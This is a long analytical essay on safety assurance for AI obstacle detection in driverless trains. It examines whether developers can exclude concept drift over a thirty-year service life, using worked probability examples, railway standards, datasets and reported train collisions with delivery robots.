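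CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from April 2026, is unlikely to help much. It introduces no new technical requirements. It adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, and mostly concerns AI tools that developers use while writing software. The working group also wants to acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that aren't safety-critical. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and CENELEC expects to publish the amendment in April 2027.

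The train's developers knew about this gap. In a February 2025 keynote, safe.trAIn (2025) stated that the standards contain no generally accepted "recipe" for showing that AI fulfils a safety integrity level. The project contributed two documents, published as DIN's *Terminology* (2025) and DIN Media's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025). Both are groundwork for a safety standard and do not replace one.

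Deutsche Bahn has a robot that photographs the underside of high-speed trains so that software can look for defects. Walter and Hegemann (2025), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, report that existing rulebooks from railways and other industries didn't cover all the AI risks they had identified. Deutsche Bahn therefore wrote its own safety requirements in twelve groups, one of which is monitoring, without waiting for a law or standard to require it. It also included the AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems, although nobody had settled whether the robot counts as one.

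### The Siemens process for updating a train's model

The safe.trAIn project itself produced some of the clearest support for presuming change. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) described how a driverless train's model should develop over its life. MLOps treats the development and operation of machine learning as a continuous cycle, in which experience from operation leads to the next version. The Siemens engineers added a safety assessor, a role missing from the version that internet companies made popular.

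Their process joins three sets of activities: engineering the train, preparing the data and the model, and arguing for safety. In each round, the engineers specify the ODD, analyse the hazards, prepare the data, train the model and test it on its own. Then they combine it with the ordinary software and test the result in simulation, and again with the real computers and sensors. Finally, they run field tests, first in "shadow mode", where the new version only collects data, and then with the new version controlling the train. Each stage supplies evidence for the safety case, which independent assessors examine before the train enters service. In service, monitors collect data for the next round.

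Zeller and colleagues consider it "very likely" that developers will update the model continuously over the product's lifetime. They argue that conventional software is supposed to be correct in every corner case, whereas a model learns from a dataset that can't contain them all. Drawing on earlier work on cars, they give three reasons for updates: anomalies discovered in operation, changes in the operating context or environment, and new legislation, which might for instance make additional test cases mandatory.

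They also want the operator to monitor the system "throughout the entire product lifetime". The monitors must discover new operating conditions, and one example is "data/concept drift discovery". A train that meets a situation nobody considered during development must handle it safely, for instance by switching to a safe state, and report back to the developers.

Marc Zeller is first author on both this 2023 paper and the 2025 paper that declares concept drift irrelevant. Most of the 2023 paper is compatible with that exclusion, although at first he seems to have changed his position without saying so.

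An anomaly in operation can occur without drift. The detector may miss a person in a wheelchair in its first week because the training data contained too few wheelchairs. The correct answer was always "obstacle", so the update fixes a weakness the detector had from the start. A changed environment is mostly data drift, which Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) still want to monitor. One can expect dozens of updates for these two reasons and still believe that P(Y|X) will never change.

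Excluding concept drift is harder to justify when legislation changes. A new law can change what trains have to stop for, which is concept drift unless the developers keep the rules outside the model, in the operator's lists. New mandatory test cases are not necessarily concept drift, since they may only check more thoroughly whether the detector does what it was always supposed to do.

Zeller and colleagues give "data/concept drift discovery" as one example, in brackets, in their description of a general process for railway systems, and the slash suggests that they weren't distinguishing carefully between data drift and concept drift. A general process may include a step that a particular detector doesn't need, so it would be unfair to treat the phrase as a considered judgement that obstacle detection suffers from concept drift. Even so, an engineer who lists concept drift among the things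 to look for in service, and drops it two years later, should explain to the assessor what is special about this detector. "Humans won't evolve" is a start, but it doesn't address the legislation that the same engineer had given as a reason for updates.

The 2023 process also makes the exclusion less dangerous than it looks. If developers revisit the model every year or so, they can check each time whether the definition of an obstacle has changed, and the exclusion would have to hold only until the next version instead of for thirty years. But this works only if someone is assigned to check, and an entry of "not relevant" in the safety case makes it less likely that anyone will.

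### What monitoring and updating cost

The reply from the other side is that watching for everything is expensive, and that the expense can itself damage safety.

False alarms are the most obvious problem. Suppose fifty trains each run sixteen hours a day, with a monitor that checks every hour whether the images still look normal, which makes 292,000 checks a year. If the monitor wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of a thousand, which would be quite good, the operator gets 292 false alarms a year, or about four every five days (these numbers are invented too). The safe state for a train is usually to stop, so if each alarm triggers it, passengers are stuck between stations and the trains behind them wait. If an alarm only sends a message to the control centre, the staff will soon learn to ignore it.

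Even a correct alarm may signal a change that doesn't matter. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes drift detection as only the first step, after which somebody has to find out how severe the change is, which data it affects and what caused it. For example, a monitor may raise an alarm because leaves have turned brown, and an engineer may then spend a week establishing that the detector it monitors still works well with brown leaves.

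If the alarm is correct and matters, the developers have to change the model, and this is where railways differ most from internet companies. According to Zeller and colleagues, updates to safety-critical railway software arrive only every few months or years because re-assessment takes so long. EN 50716 requires revalidation, regression tests and re-assessment of each change, to an extent that depends on the safety integrity level. These checks are useful because a retrained model may learn the new obstacles but get worse at the old ones. However, a monitor may detect a problem long before anybody is allowed to fix it.

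Continuous updating also makes the safety case harder to write. SafeTRANS, a German network for safety in transport systems, points out that the evidence no longer has a fixed end product to describe. Zeller and colleagues leave related questions open, including how assessors could reuse earlier results when only part of a system has changed, and they don't estimate the costs.

Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to worry. UNIFE (2025), the European rail supply industry association, complains that new digital rules severely affect costs and punctual delivery when they arrive mid-contract, because railway projects are long and complex and involve many tiers of suppliers. UNIFE was lobbying for exemptions from EU laws, so it may have overstated the effect, and it wasn't discussing drift monitors. But a supplier that has sold a train with a frozen detector would face a similar problem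 if someone later demanded fresh labels for the next thirty years.

These drawbacks are real, but they apply to some kinds of monitoring much more than others. Discovering a problem is useful even if the update takes two years, because the operator can run the trains more slowly in the meantime or put an attendant back on board. Comparing the camera with the lidar uses equipment that is already on the train. Keeping a record of changes to the operating rules takes one person and a spreadsheet. The FDA's system of approving planned changes in advance suggests that regulators can make some updates easier without giving up control over them.

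The cost objection is much stronger against a programme that collects and labels images from service every year to check whether the correct answers have changed. Dangerous encounters are so rare that the programme may have very little to label, so d could be low as well. An operator could reasonably decline to pay for it if p is tiny. Whether p is that small depends on what will happen on and around the tracks, which the operator cannot determine from the standards or the budget.

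## Whether a stable object makes a stable concept

Zeller and Schnitzer exclude concept drift on the grounds that obstacles won't change significantly, but excluding it requires P(Y|X) to stay the same. Even if people look exactly the same in 2055 as they do today, a particular image could have become much more or less likely to show a person.

The premise that the sensor data determine the answer is meant to justify inferring a stable concept from a stable object. When the data don't determine it, the answer also depends on how many people are around and how many other things look like people from a distance.

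### An ambiguous patch far down the track

Suppose the detector first picks out candidate patches, small regions of the image that stand out from the background. One of them is a dark smudge, taller than it is wide. Call its pixel pattern x. Let people be 1% of all candidate patches. A person at this distance produces a smudge like x 20% of the time, and everything else (signposts, bushes, shadows) does so 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

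P(person | x) = (0.01 · 0.20) / (0.01 · 0.20 + 0.99 · 0.01) = 0.0020 / 0.0119 ≈ 17%

A patch that contains a person is twenty times as likely to look like x as one that doesn't. But patches without a person are 99 times as common, so about five out of six patches that look like x contain no person.

As with the housing estate, this probability changes even if only the number of people changes. If the railway closes a footbridge and people become 3% of candidate patches, the probability rises to about 38%.

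P(Y|X) can also change while the people's appearance and number stay fixed. Suppose the operator puts up slim marker posts along the line, about as tall as a person, so that other things now produce the smudge 4% of the time. P(Y|X) would fall by more than two thirds, to about 5%. Even so, Zeller and Schnitzer's assumption about "the obstacles to be detected" would still be true, because marker posts beside the line aren't obstacles.

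If only people ever produce x, the probability that the smudge is a person stays at 100%, however common people are. A tiny chance of confusion has little effect. If other things produce x once in a million patches, the probability is 99.95%, and with three times as many people it is 99.98%. The exclusion is therefore strongest where the image alone determines the answer, and it gets weaker as images become more ambiguous.

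### Predicting a cause from its effect

The remark about evolution would be a strong argument for a different kind of prediction. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes problems in which the input causes the output from those in which the output causes the input.

Schölkopf and colleagues give splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins the copy of a gene, as one example of the causal direction. A model predicts the result from the genetic sequence, so P(Y|X) describes the cell's splicing machinery. This machinery works the same way on any sequence, and they think one may assume that evolution has kept it stable across species. A change in P(X) then gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), so a biologist could hope to use what a model learned from one species on another with quite different sequences.

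Reading handwritten digits is an anticausal problem, because it means inferring a cause, the digit the writer intended (Y), from its effect, the image (X). The stable part is P(X|Y), how an intended 7 turns into ink. P(Y|X) also depends on P(Y), how often people write a 7, so it changes when P(Y) does. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), machine-learning classifiers seemed to solve anticausal problems more often than causal ones.

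Obstacle detection is anticausal too, since the person on the track causes the image. Because humans won't evolve, there is good reason to expect P(X|Y) to stay the same for people. But excluding concept drift requires a stable P(Y|X). The same sort of reason would support that in the splicing problem, but it doesn't for the train.

Schölkopf and colleagues don't prove theorems in this paper, and they assume that no hidden factor influences both cause and effect. On railways, the weather is an obvious hidden factor, because heavy rain keeps people at home and also blurs the image. The split between a fixed mechanism and a varying number of people is therefore only approximate here. But a hidden common cause is another way for P(Y|X) to change, so it doesn't support excluding concept drift.

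The theory has a practical use as well. If only P(Y) has changed, one can sometimes work out the new P(Y) from unlabelled inputs. In the example above, smudges make up 1.19% of patches at first. After the footbridge closes they make up 1.57%, and solving

0.0157 = s · 0.20 + (1 − s) · 0.01

for the share of people s gives 3%, which is right. But the engineer has to know that P(X|Y) is unchanged. After the marker posts go up, smudges make up 4.16% of patches, and the same equation gives 17% people when the true figure is still 1%. The engineer would conclude that a smudge is a person with a probability of 80%, and the correct figure is 5%. Schölkopf and colleagues accordingly start by deciding which of the two distributions has changed. With a single kind of smudge to count, nobody could decide that from the images alone.

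### How much of the picture is left at braking distance

Whether an image is enough to identify an object depends mostly on the object's distance, and trains need to identify objects from far away. In *OSDaR23*, a public dataset of German railway scenes, Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) put the braking distance of rail vehicles at about five times that of road vehicles. A train also can't swerve, so it can only whistle or brake. They conclude that training data should show objects several hundred metres away.

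Their recording vehicle carried colour cameras with images 4,112 pixels wide and infrared cameras with images 640 pixels wide. The table below gives the height in pixels of a person 1.80 m tall at the point where the train has to start braking. It assumes that both cameras cover a 20-degree angle, that the train brakes at 1 m/s², and that there is no reaction delay.

| Speed | Braking distance | Height in the colour image | Height in the infrared image |
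|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 62 m | 344 pixels | 53 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 386 m | 55 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 556 m | 38 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 988 m | 21 pixels | 3 pixels |

At 40 km/h, a person is unmistakable in the colour image. At 160 km/h, the infrared camera shows a person as three stacked pixels, which could easily be a signpost. The colour image is better but is less reliable in darkness, fog and low contrast.

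*Beyond object identification*, a study of how train drivers judge the risk of collision, gives terms some researchers use that help separate the questions about such a patch. Detection means deciding that something is there, recognition means deciding whether it is a person, an animal or a vehicle, and identification means describing it in detail, for example as a worker in a safety vest. A detector may detect a distant object but fail to recognize it. If any large thing between the rails counts as an obstacle, detection is enough, and confusing a person with a fallen post does no harm. If the patch might be a person on the rails or a post beside them, the detector also has to work out where the object is standing.

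Human drivers have the same difficulty. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects the published measurements. In German field experiments, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 m by day, or 400 m if the person wore a safety jacket, and at less than 60 m at night with or without the jacket. Accident data from one undisclosed European region suggest that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only 12% across all conditions.

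A driverless train's software keeps updating its estimate of each object, so it could also delay its decision until the estimate is certain. At 240 m a person is 88 pixels tall in the example's colour image, which should leave little doubt. But a train that starts braking there from 100 km/h would still be travelling at about 61 km/h when it reached the person. A developer can make the premise true by delaying the detector's decision, but the train would then either hit the person at a higher speed or need a slower timetable.

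Speed limits change this trade-off considerably. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) restrict their analysis to driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) consider convincing safety assurance for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for a similar reason. The slow trains they have in mind are also the ones for which excluding drift is easiest to defend, though neither paper is about drift.

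No camera can remove the ambiguity about where an object will go next. Tagiew and colleagues count an object as an obstacle only if it is in the train's path, and the system has to predict the object's movement to tell whether a collision is likely. *Beyond object identification* (2024) goes further and argues that inaccurate identification may not be the main concern, because the system still has to decide whether a potential obstacle poses a risk and calls for a response. Suppose a perfectly sharp image shows a man standing two metres from the rails, and one in a thousand people in that position steps onto the track before the train arrives. Suppose also that ten years later the figure is three in a thousand, because more people walk about in headphones. If Y means "will be in the way", P(Y|X) has tripled, although neither the image nor the kind of object in it has changed.

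If Y means "is on the track now", this problem moves from the detector to whatever software assesses the situation. The train's architecture keeps the two separate, so its developers can say that their exclusion covers only the detector, although Zeller and Schnitzer don't say this.

### How often P(Y|X) moves in practice

Researchers have tried to measure how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from a change in P(Y|X) and how much from a change in P(X). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do it by comparing old and new data on the inputs that are common in both. Let R_old(x) be the model's average error on input x in the old data and R_new(x) its average error on the same input in the new data. Let S be the distribution of the shared inputs. Then

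new error − old error = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_S[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new])

where E is an average over the inputs named in its subscript. In the middle term the inputs stay the same and only the answers to them change, so this is the part due to P(Y|X). The first and last terms are due to P(X). To find the shared inputs, Cai and colleagues train a second model to guess whether an input is old or new, and give the most weight to inputs on which it can't tell.

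They tested this on a model that predicts from American census data whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded age and background had a different chance of having a job in each state. The method correctly attributed much of the loss in accuracy to a change in P(Y|X). When they added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

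*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method on a larger scale. It used five datasets of census and traffic records, 22 learning methods and more than 86,000 model configurations, and examined 169 pairs of places or times between which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same finding.) The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind of shift.

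This is weaker evidence against a stable P(Y|X) than it appears, because nearly all of these comparisons are between places, such as California and Puerto Rico, or New York and Bogotá. In the comparison over time that Liu and colleagues single out, between 2010 and 2017, only 13% of the loss came from changes in P(Y|X). They note that changes in P(X) were prominent only in the shifts over time. This favours the exclusion a little, but it is one dataset over seven years, and the train must last thirty years.

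Liu and colleagues also doubt that the result carries over to images. They guess that P(Y|X) changes in tabular data because important columns are missing, as education was in West Virginia. Images usually contain most of the information needed, and people label them by looking at them, so they expect strong changes in P(Y|X) to be less likely in vision unless the labels are very noisy.

This is plausible for close-up images, but less convincing when a person on the track is so far away that they appear as three infrared pixels. Like a census table without the education column, those pixels lack the information that would settle the classification. Obstacle detection therefore loses the advantage that images have over tables as the person gets further away.

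The point about labels is also weaker for a train than for a benchmark. In a benchmark, the correct answer is whatever the annotator wrote down, so P(Y|X) doesn't change as long as annotators keep judging pictures the same way. For the train, the correct answer is what is actually on the track, which may differ from the label when an annotator has to guess whether a smudge is a person.

Cai and colleagues tested one image task, classifying land use from satellite pictures. The training images were from before 2013, and the test images were from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of regions. For a normally trained network, most of the loss in performance came from changes in the inputs, as Liu and colleagues would expect. Cai and colleagues measured this on the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image just before it makes its decision.

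A second network, trained so that its features did not reveal whether an image was old or new, lost less accuracy to changes in the inputs but much more to changes in the relation between features and answers. Overall, it did no better than the first. The images and their correct answers were the same for both networks. The relation between features and answers can therefore be unstable for a network that discards the details distinguishing a person from a post, even if the full image is enough to tell them apart. The exclusion protects a real detector only if the answer is clear from what the detector keeps of the image.

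### Why a frozen detector may not suffer

The best point in the exclusion's favour is that P(Y|X) can change a great deal without the detector missing a larger share of people.

As long as nobody changes its threshold, the level of confidence at which it raises an alarm, a frozen detector keeps its recall under label shift. The same goes for new look-alikes, which don't alter how people appear in images. Suppose the detector finds 99% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other patches. Among 10,000 candidate patches this gives:

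| Situation | People found | People missed | False alarms | False share of alarms | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are 1% of patches | 99 | 1 | 99 | 50% | 1% |
| People become 3% of patches | 297 | 3 | 97 | 25% | 1% |
| Look-alikes raise false alarms to 4% of other patches | 99 | 1 | 396 | 80% | 1% |

The values in the last column do not change. Closing the footbridge and putting up the marker posts both change P(Y|X) for ambiguous images, but neither makes the detector more likely to miss a person who is there. Since the project set its target as a PFD, the detector would still meet it.

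The right decision may not change either. With a 17% chance that the smudge is a person, braking is worthwhile if hitting someone is at least five times as bad as stopping for nothing. At 38% the threshold is 1.6 times, and at 5% it is about twenty times. Almost anyone would say that hitting someone is far more than twenty times as bad, so the train should brake in all three cases.

A constant PFD does not guarantee the safety of passengers and people on the track, though, because collisions still rise with the number of demands. A limit on failures per hour would reveal this increase. Gleirscher and colleagues define the hazard as the detector signalling "no obstacle" when there is one, and allow it at most once in ten million hours. The actual hazard rate triples when the number of people on the track triples, while the PFD stays at 1%.

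The protection also depends on nobody changing the detector. After the marker posts go up, four out of five alarms are false, and sooner or later someone will ask for a higher threshold. If the detector then stops flagging smudges like x, it will miss 20% of the people at that distance until the train gets closer.

Software that adjusts itself to the number of people could do the same damage without anyone requesting a change. Schölkopf and colleagues show how to correct P(Y|X) with Bayes' rule when P(Y) changes, which is sensible if the aim is to minimize errors. Suppose a detector with this correction reports every patch with at least a 10% chance of being a person. At first it reports the smudge, which has a 17% chance. Then the railway builds a fence, people drop from 1% of patches to 0.1%, and the corrected probability falls to about 2%. The detector stops reporting smudges, so at long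 range it is much more likely to miss the few people who climb the fence. The frozen model is the better choice here for a safety function with a target per demand.

All of this holds for pure label shift and for new look-alikes, but real changes often fit neither case. Tagiew and Balaji cite Russian field experiments in which an adult-sized target was detectable at 323 m on average and a child-sized one at 186 m. Suppose a detector finds 99.5% of adults and 97% of children, and a fifth of the people on the track are children. Its PFD is 1%. If a school opens next to the line and half the people on the track are now children, the PFD rises to 1.75%, which misses the detector's target, although no child looks any different from before. Strictly, this is a change in the mix of people rather than concept drift, since a clear picture of a child meant "obstacle" all along. Only a monitor for data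 drift, which is missing here, would catch it.

### When a new camera gives old numbers a new meaning

A changed instrument is more dangerous than a changed number of people, because it can alter P(Y|X) and recall together.

The infrared images in OSDaR23 have 256 shades of grey, from 0 to 255. Suppose the train's old thermal camera spreads the range from −20 °C to 60 °C evenly over these shades. A face at 30 °C then gets the value 159, and a signpost at 15 °C gets 112. After fifteen years the camera breaks, and because the manufacturer no longer makes it, the workshop fits its successor, which spreads −40 °C to 120 °C over the same shades. The face now gets 112, the value the signpost had with the old camera.

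So an upright patch with the value 112 used to be a signpost and is now a person. The detector receives the same input, but the correct label has changed, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the causes of a shift in P(Y|X). Unlike the marker posts, the new camera also changes P(X|Y), because people no longer produce the same values. A detector that learned to look for people around 159 will start to miss them.

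The relation between temperatures and people has not changed, so whether this counts as concept drift depends on whether X is the temperature of the scene or the number the camera delivers. The detector receives only the number, so a safety case for the detector has to define X as that number.

The problem is fairly simple to fix once somebody knows about it. Software can convert the new camera's values to temperatures and then to the old scale, so that a face has a value of about 159 again. But it can't restore the detail lost because each shade now covers about 0.6 °C instead of about 0.3 °C. That loss may matter on a summer evening, when the ballast is nearly as warm as a person, so the converted images need testing too. A mechanic who swaps a broken camera for its official replacement may not realise that any testing is needed.

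## Whether obstacles and their definition stay the same over a train's life

Zeller and Schnitzer forecast about thirty years ahead, and one way to test such a forecast is to imagine making it thirty years ago. An engineer who predicted in 1996 that people, trees and cows would look much the same in 2026 would have been right. But her training images would have contained no e-scooters or delivery robots, and she couldn't have known what the operator's rules would require when a train encountered either.

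Over a train's life, familiar obstacles can take on a new look, such as a person riding an e-scooter, and new kinds of objects can appear, such as delivery robots. A new rule can also change what the train must stop for, even if everything on the track looks the same. Only the new rule is clearly concept drift in the narrow sense. New looks and new objects are usually data drift, so Zeller and Schnitzer can accept that both will occur and still exclude concept drift. However, a new look or a new object can still push the detector past its 1% limit.

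### People who look different

Germany legalised e-scooters on public roads in June 2019. A German railway recording from 2015 would show almost none, but a detector in service today has to find people riding them over level crossings.

The correct label for an image of someone standing on an e-scooter in the middle of the track hasn't changed; it would have been "obstacle" in 2015 too. P(X|Y) has changed, because images of people on the track now include e-scooter riders, who hardly ever appeared in them before. P(X) has changed with it, but P(Y|X) for a clear image is still 1.

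*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) gives a similar case as an example of concept drift, in which facial recognition had to cope with masks during the coronavirus pandemic. The survey uses the term in the wide sense. In the narrow sense, masks are data drift, since a masked face still belongs to the same person. Even so, some people's phones failed to unlock.

For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) collected more than 8,000 street images in Gothenburg over a full year and trained three detectors to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, parked bicycles and parked e-scooters. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 0.726 on new images, where 1 would be perfect (the abstract gives 0.723). The score also falls when the detector draws its box too large or mistakes a rider for a pedestrian, so it doesn't imply that the detector misses 27% of riders.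 Neither of these errors matters much for a train, which has to brake for riders and pedestrians alike. The train's safety case needs the share of riders that a detector misses from several hundred metres away, which can't be derived from a score measured on Gothenburg's cycle paths.

Rasch and Pai criticise older datasets for labelling both pedestrians and riders as "person". For the train, this coarse label is an advantage because it will still be correct for whatever people ride in 2050. Omissions are the bigger problem. Some older datasets contain no e-scooters, and the Gothenburg dataset excludes mopeds and large delivery bikes because they were too rare. Excluding them was sensible in 2025, but it will leave a gap if delivery bikes have become common by 2040.

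One detail in the Gothenburg data supports Zeller and Schnitzer. Three people independently labelled the same 258 images, and they agreed about as well on parked e-scooters that were small in the image (0.670, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) as on parked bicycles of that size (0.676). Bicycles have been around for well over a century, so the difficulty seems to come from the object's size in the image rather than its novelty.

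Speed is a more serious difference. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, in *E-Scooter rider detection and classification in dense urban environments*, note that e-scooter riders look like pedestrians but can reach 45 km/h. At that speed, a rider reaches a level crossing 25 m away in two seconds, while someone walking at 5 km/h takes 18. If the train is ten seconds away, software that treats the rider as a walker will predict that the track will be clear.

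If Y means "will be in the way", e-scooters have caused some real concept drift. A single distant image of an upright figure near a crossing now indicates a higher chance of a collision than it did in 2015, because some of those figures are riding e-scooters. Software that follows the figure over several images can measure its speed and correct an estimate that is too low, if there is enough time.

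### Delivery robots and what trains meet

On 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train crushed a food-delivery robot at a level crossing in Miami. A member of Congress then asked the US National Transportation Safety Board whether it was studying autonomous vehicles at railway crossings, according to Lassen's *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) reports that the robot belonged to Coco Robotics and had been stuck on the track for about 15 minutes. The company blamed a rare hardware failure, and nobody was hurt. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) also covers the collision, but places it in Fort Lauderdale, and adds that such robots are becoming more common across South Florida. A freight train had earlier run over a Starship robot in Oregon, as reported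 in Autoblog's *Autonomous food delivery pod meets fiery end under train* (2022).

Strictly speaking, the arrival of delivery robots doesn't change P(Y|X). By definition

P(Y | x) = P(x, Y) / P(x)

and before anybody had built such a robot, P(x) was zero for every clear picture of one. One can't divide by zero, so there was no old answer that could have become wrong. The detector still has to produce some output when it sees its first robot, and nobody has tested what that will be.

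The right output is also unclear. The train has to detect people and any objects large enough to endanger it, and the Florida collision damaged the robot much more than the train. An operator could reasonably put delivery robots on the list of things to ignore. But a bystander might run onto the track to rescue the robot, and the train would then have to detect a person bending over behind a box, which is rare in any training set.

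Two reported collisions between trains and delivery robots, about four years apart, show that a new kind of object can reach the tracks well within a train's life. Neither collision harmed anyone, and together they don't show that the robots are a danger to trains. How much new kinds of object matter depends on how common they become among everything trains meet.

The broad categories of obstacle support excluding concept drift. In *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, Tagiew (2023) calculates from EU and German statistics that about 70% of fatal accident scenarios on railways are collisions with a person and about 24% are collisions with a passenger car. Neither category is new, so new objects must come mostly from the remaining 6%, or from people and cars that look unusual. Tagiew's list of obstacles from outside the railway also includes large animals, trees, rocks,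 floods and fires, and he notes that obstacles can hang from the overhead line or float in the air.

Fatal accidents are only a small part of what drivers encounter. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, asked 68 Serbian train drivers, with 21.7 years of experience on average, which dangerous events they had been through. Leaving out encounters with other trains, their answers add up as follows:

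| What the drivers met | Collisions | Near misses | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53 | 255 | 42% |
| Road users at level crossings | 69 | 217 | 39% |
| Objects that endanger the train | 27 | 54 | 11% |
| Large animals | 18 | 37 | 8% |

That makes 730 events in nearly 1,500 years of driving, or about one every two years per driver. Many of the numbers are estimates from memory, and the collisions with people include suicides, so the shares are rough.

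Official statistics would be of little use to a developer who wanted to show that this mix is stable. Accident statistics leave out most encounters, because most end without harm, and they don't separate types of obstacle finely enough to show whether fallen trees, dogs or robots make up a growing share of what trains meet. Rosić and colleagues report that moving trains killed more than 600 people on European railways in 2019, not counting suicides, and that between 250 and 300 people die at level crossings every year. They also describe European rail safety as constantly improving, but fewer deaths could mean that fewer people walk on the tracks, which would leave the PFD unchanged. Among the national authorities, they found the most detailed records in Denmark, where the safety authority also counts near misses with some types of obstacle.

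### How small a group can break the 1% target

Suppose the tests show that the detector finds 99.275% of dangerous obstacles, so its PFD is 0.725% and it meets the 1% target with a margin of 0.275 percentage points. Then a new group of obstacles appears, of which the frozen detector finds only 80%. All these figures are illustrative. If the new group makes up a share s of all encounters,

PFD = (1 − s) · 0.725% + s · 20%

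The PFD reaches 1% when s = 0.275 / 19.275, or about 1.4%. If the group makes up 2% of encounters, the PFD is about 1.11% and the detector no longer meets its target, although it finds the old obstacles as reliably as before.

The assumption of 80% isn't absurd. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI for railways, gives 80–99% as the accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and that refers to things they were trained on. But the result depends heavily on this number:

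| Share of the new group that the detector finds | Share of encounters at which the PFD passes 1% | PFD if the group makes up 2% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.4% | 0.81% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 0.91% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 1.11% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 1.71% |
| 0% | 0.3% | 2.71% |

New kinds of object threaten the target more than changes in how people look or travel. People on e-scooters still have heads, arms and legs, so a good detector of people might well find 95% of them. They would then have to make up more than 6% of all encounters for the detector to fall short of the target, which seems unlikely on a railway line. If the detector always misses an object that resembles nothing in the training data, it falls short once that object makes up about one in 360 encounters.

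In the Serbian survey, 1.4% of the 730 events is about ten, so about ten encounters with something new, spread over 68 drivers' careers, would have used up the margin.

That margin also has to cover all the changes over thirty years combined. If e-scooter riders and some new vehicle each make up 1% of encounters, and the detector finds 80% of each, it still meets the target with either group alone but misses it with both.

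Meeting the target isn't always enough, either. Suppose wheelchair users are 1% of encounters and the detector finds 80% of them. The PFD is then 0.92%, which meets the target, yet the detector misses one wheelchair user in five. Wheelchair users may also need more time than most people to get off a crossing. An average over all obstacles doesn't show how often the detector misses a particular group, so the developers would have to test such groups separately, and they may not have the images to do so. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents a new dataset for finding people on railways, lists only a few other datasets recorded from real trains that have any objects marked in them.

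### A detector that only has to know the track

The most promising way to handle new kinds of obstacles is to have the detector learn what clear track looks like and report everything else. It then doesn't need to know what obstacles look like, so it should also report delivery robots and whatever vehicles people ride in 2050.

Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues were among the first to try this on railways, in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023). They trained a small neural network to decide for each pixel whether the 21-pixel-wide patch around it shows railway or something else. They used images of clear track as examples of railway and more than a million everyday photographs as examples of everything else. In operation, software would use a map and the train's exact position to work out which pixels should show track. If the network classifies enough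 of those pixels as something else, there may be an obstacle.

The view is deliberately narrow so that the network can't learn to treat whatever lies between two rails as railway. A larger network that sees more of the picture at once tends to learn this shortcut, because its training data contains no exceptions, and it then misses small objects and objects the colour of the ballast.

Brucker and colleagues tested their method on 7,142 railway images into which they had pasted objects from other photographs. Their method had an F1 score of 0.863, compared with 0.535 for the best existing method they compared it with. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

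That is a big improvement but still far from good enough for the train. If the method found 99% of the obstacles, an F1 score of 0.863 would mean that nearly a quarter of its alarms were wrong, even on images full of pasted obstacles. Real track is almost always empty, so Tagiew argues that false alarms must be much rarer than misses, and adds that many trains can't release the emergency brake until they have stopped completely.

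The method also wrongly classified a sandy stretch of track as an anomaly, because the training images contained hardly any sand between the rails. It therefore assumes that the track keeps its appearance, though not that obstacles keep theirs. This is a better assumption for a railway, because the company that maintains the line knows when it lays new sleepers and could have them photographed before the first driverless train runs over them. However, snow and weeds also change the track's appearance, and their timing isn't planned.

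The software will also check the wrong pixels if the map or the train's position is wrong, and it ignores everything outside the track. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) includes among the typical safety goals that the train recognises people in its "suction area", the zone beside the track where the rush of air can pull them in. Someone standing there doesn't cover any of the track, so the software won't report them. Detecting them would require a conventional person detector, which would again rely on people looking as they did in training.

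Newer systems recognise far more kinds of object than those of 2023. The foundation models behind Siemens Mobility's detector may well allow it to detect a robot, even if no railway recording contains one. That makes the cases in the lower rows of the table less likely, but nobody can yet test the detector on the objects of 2050.

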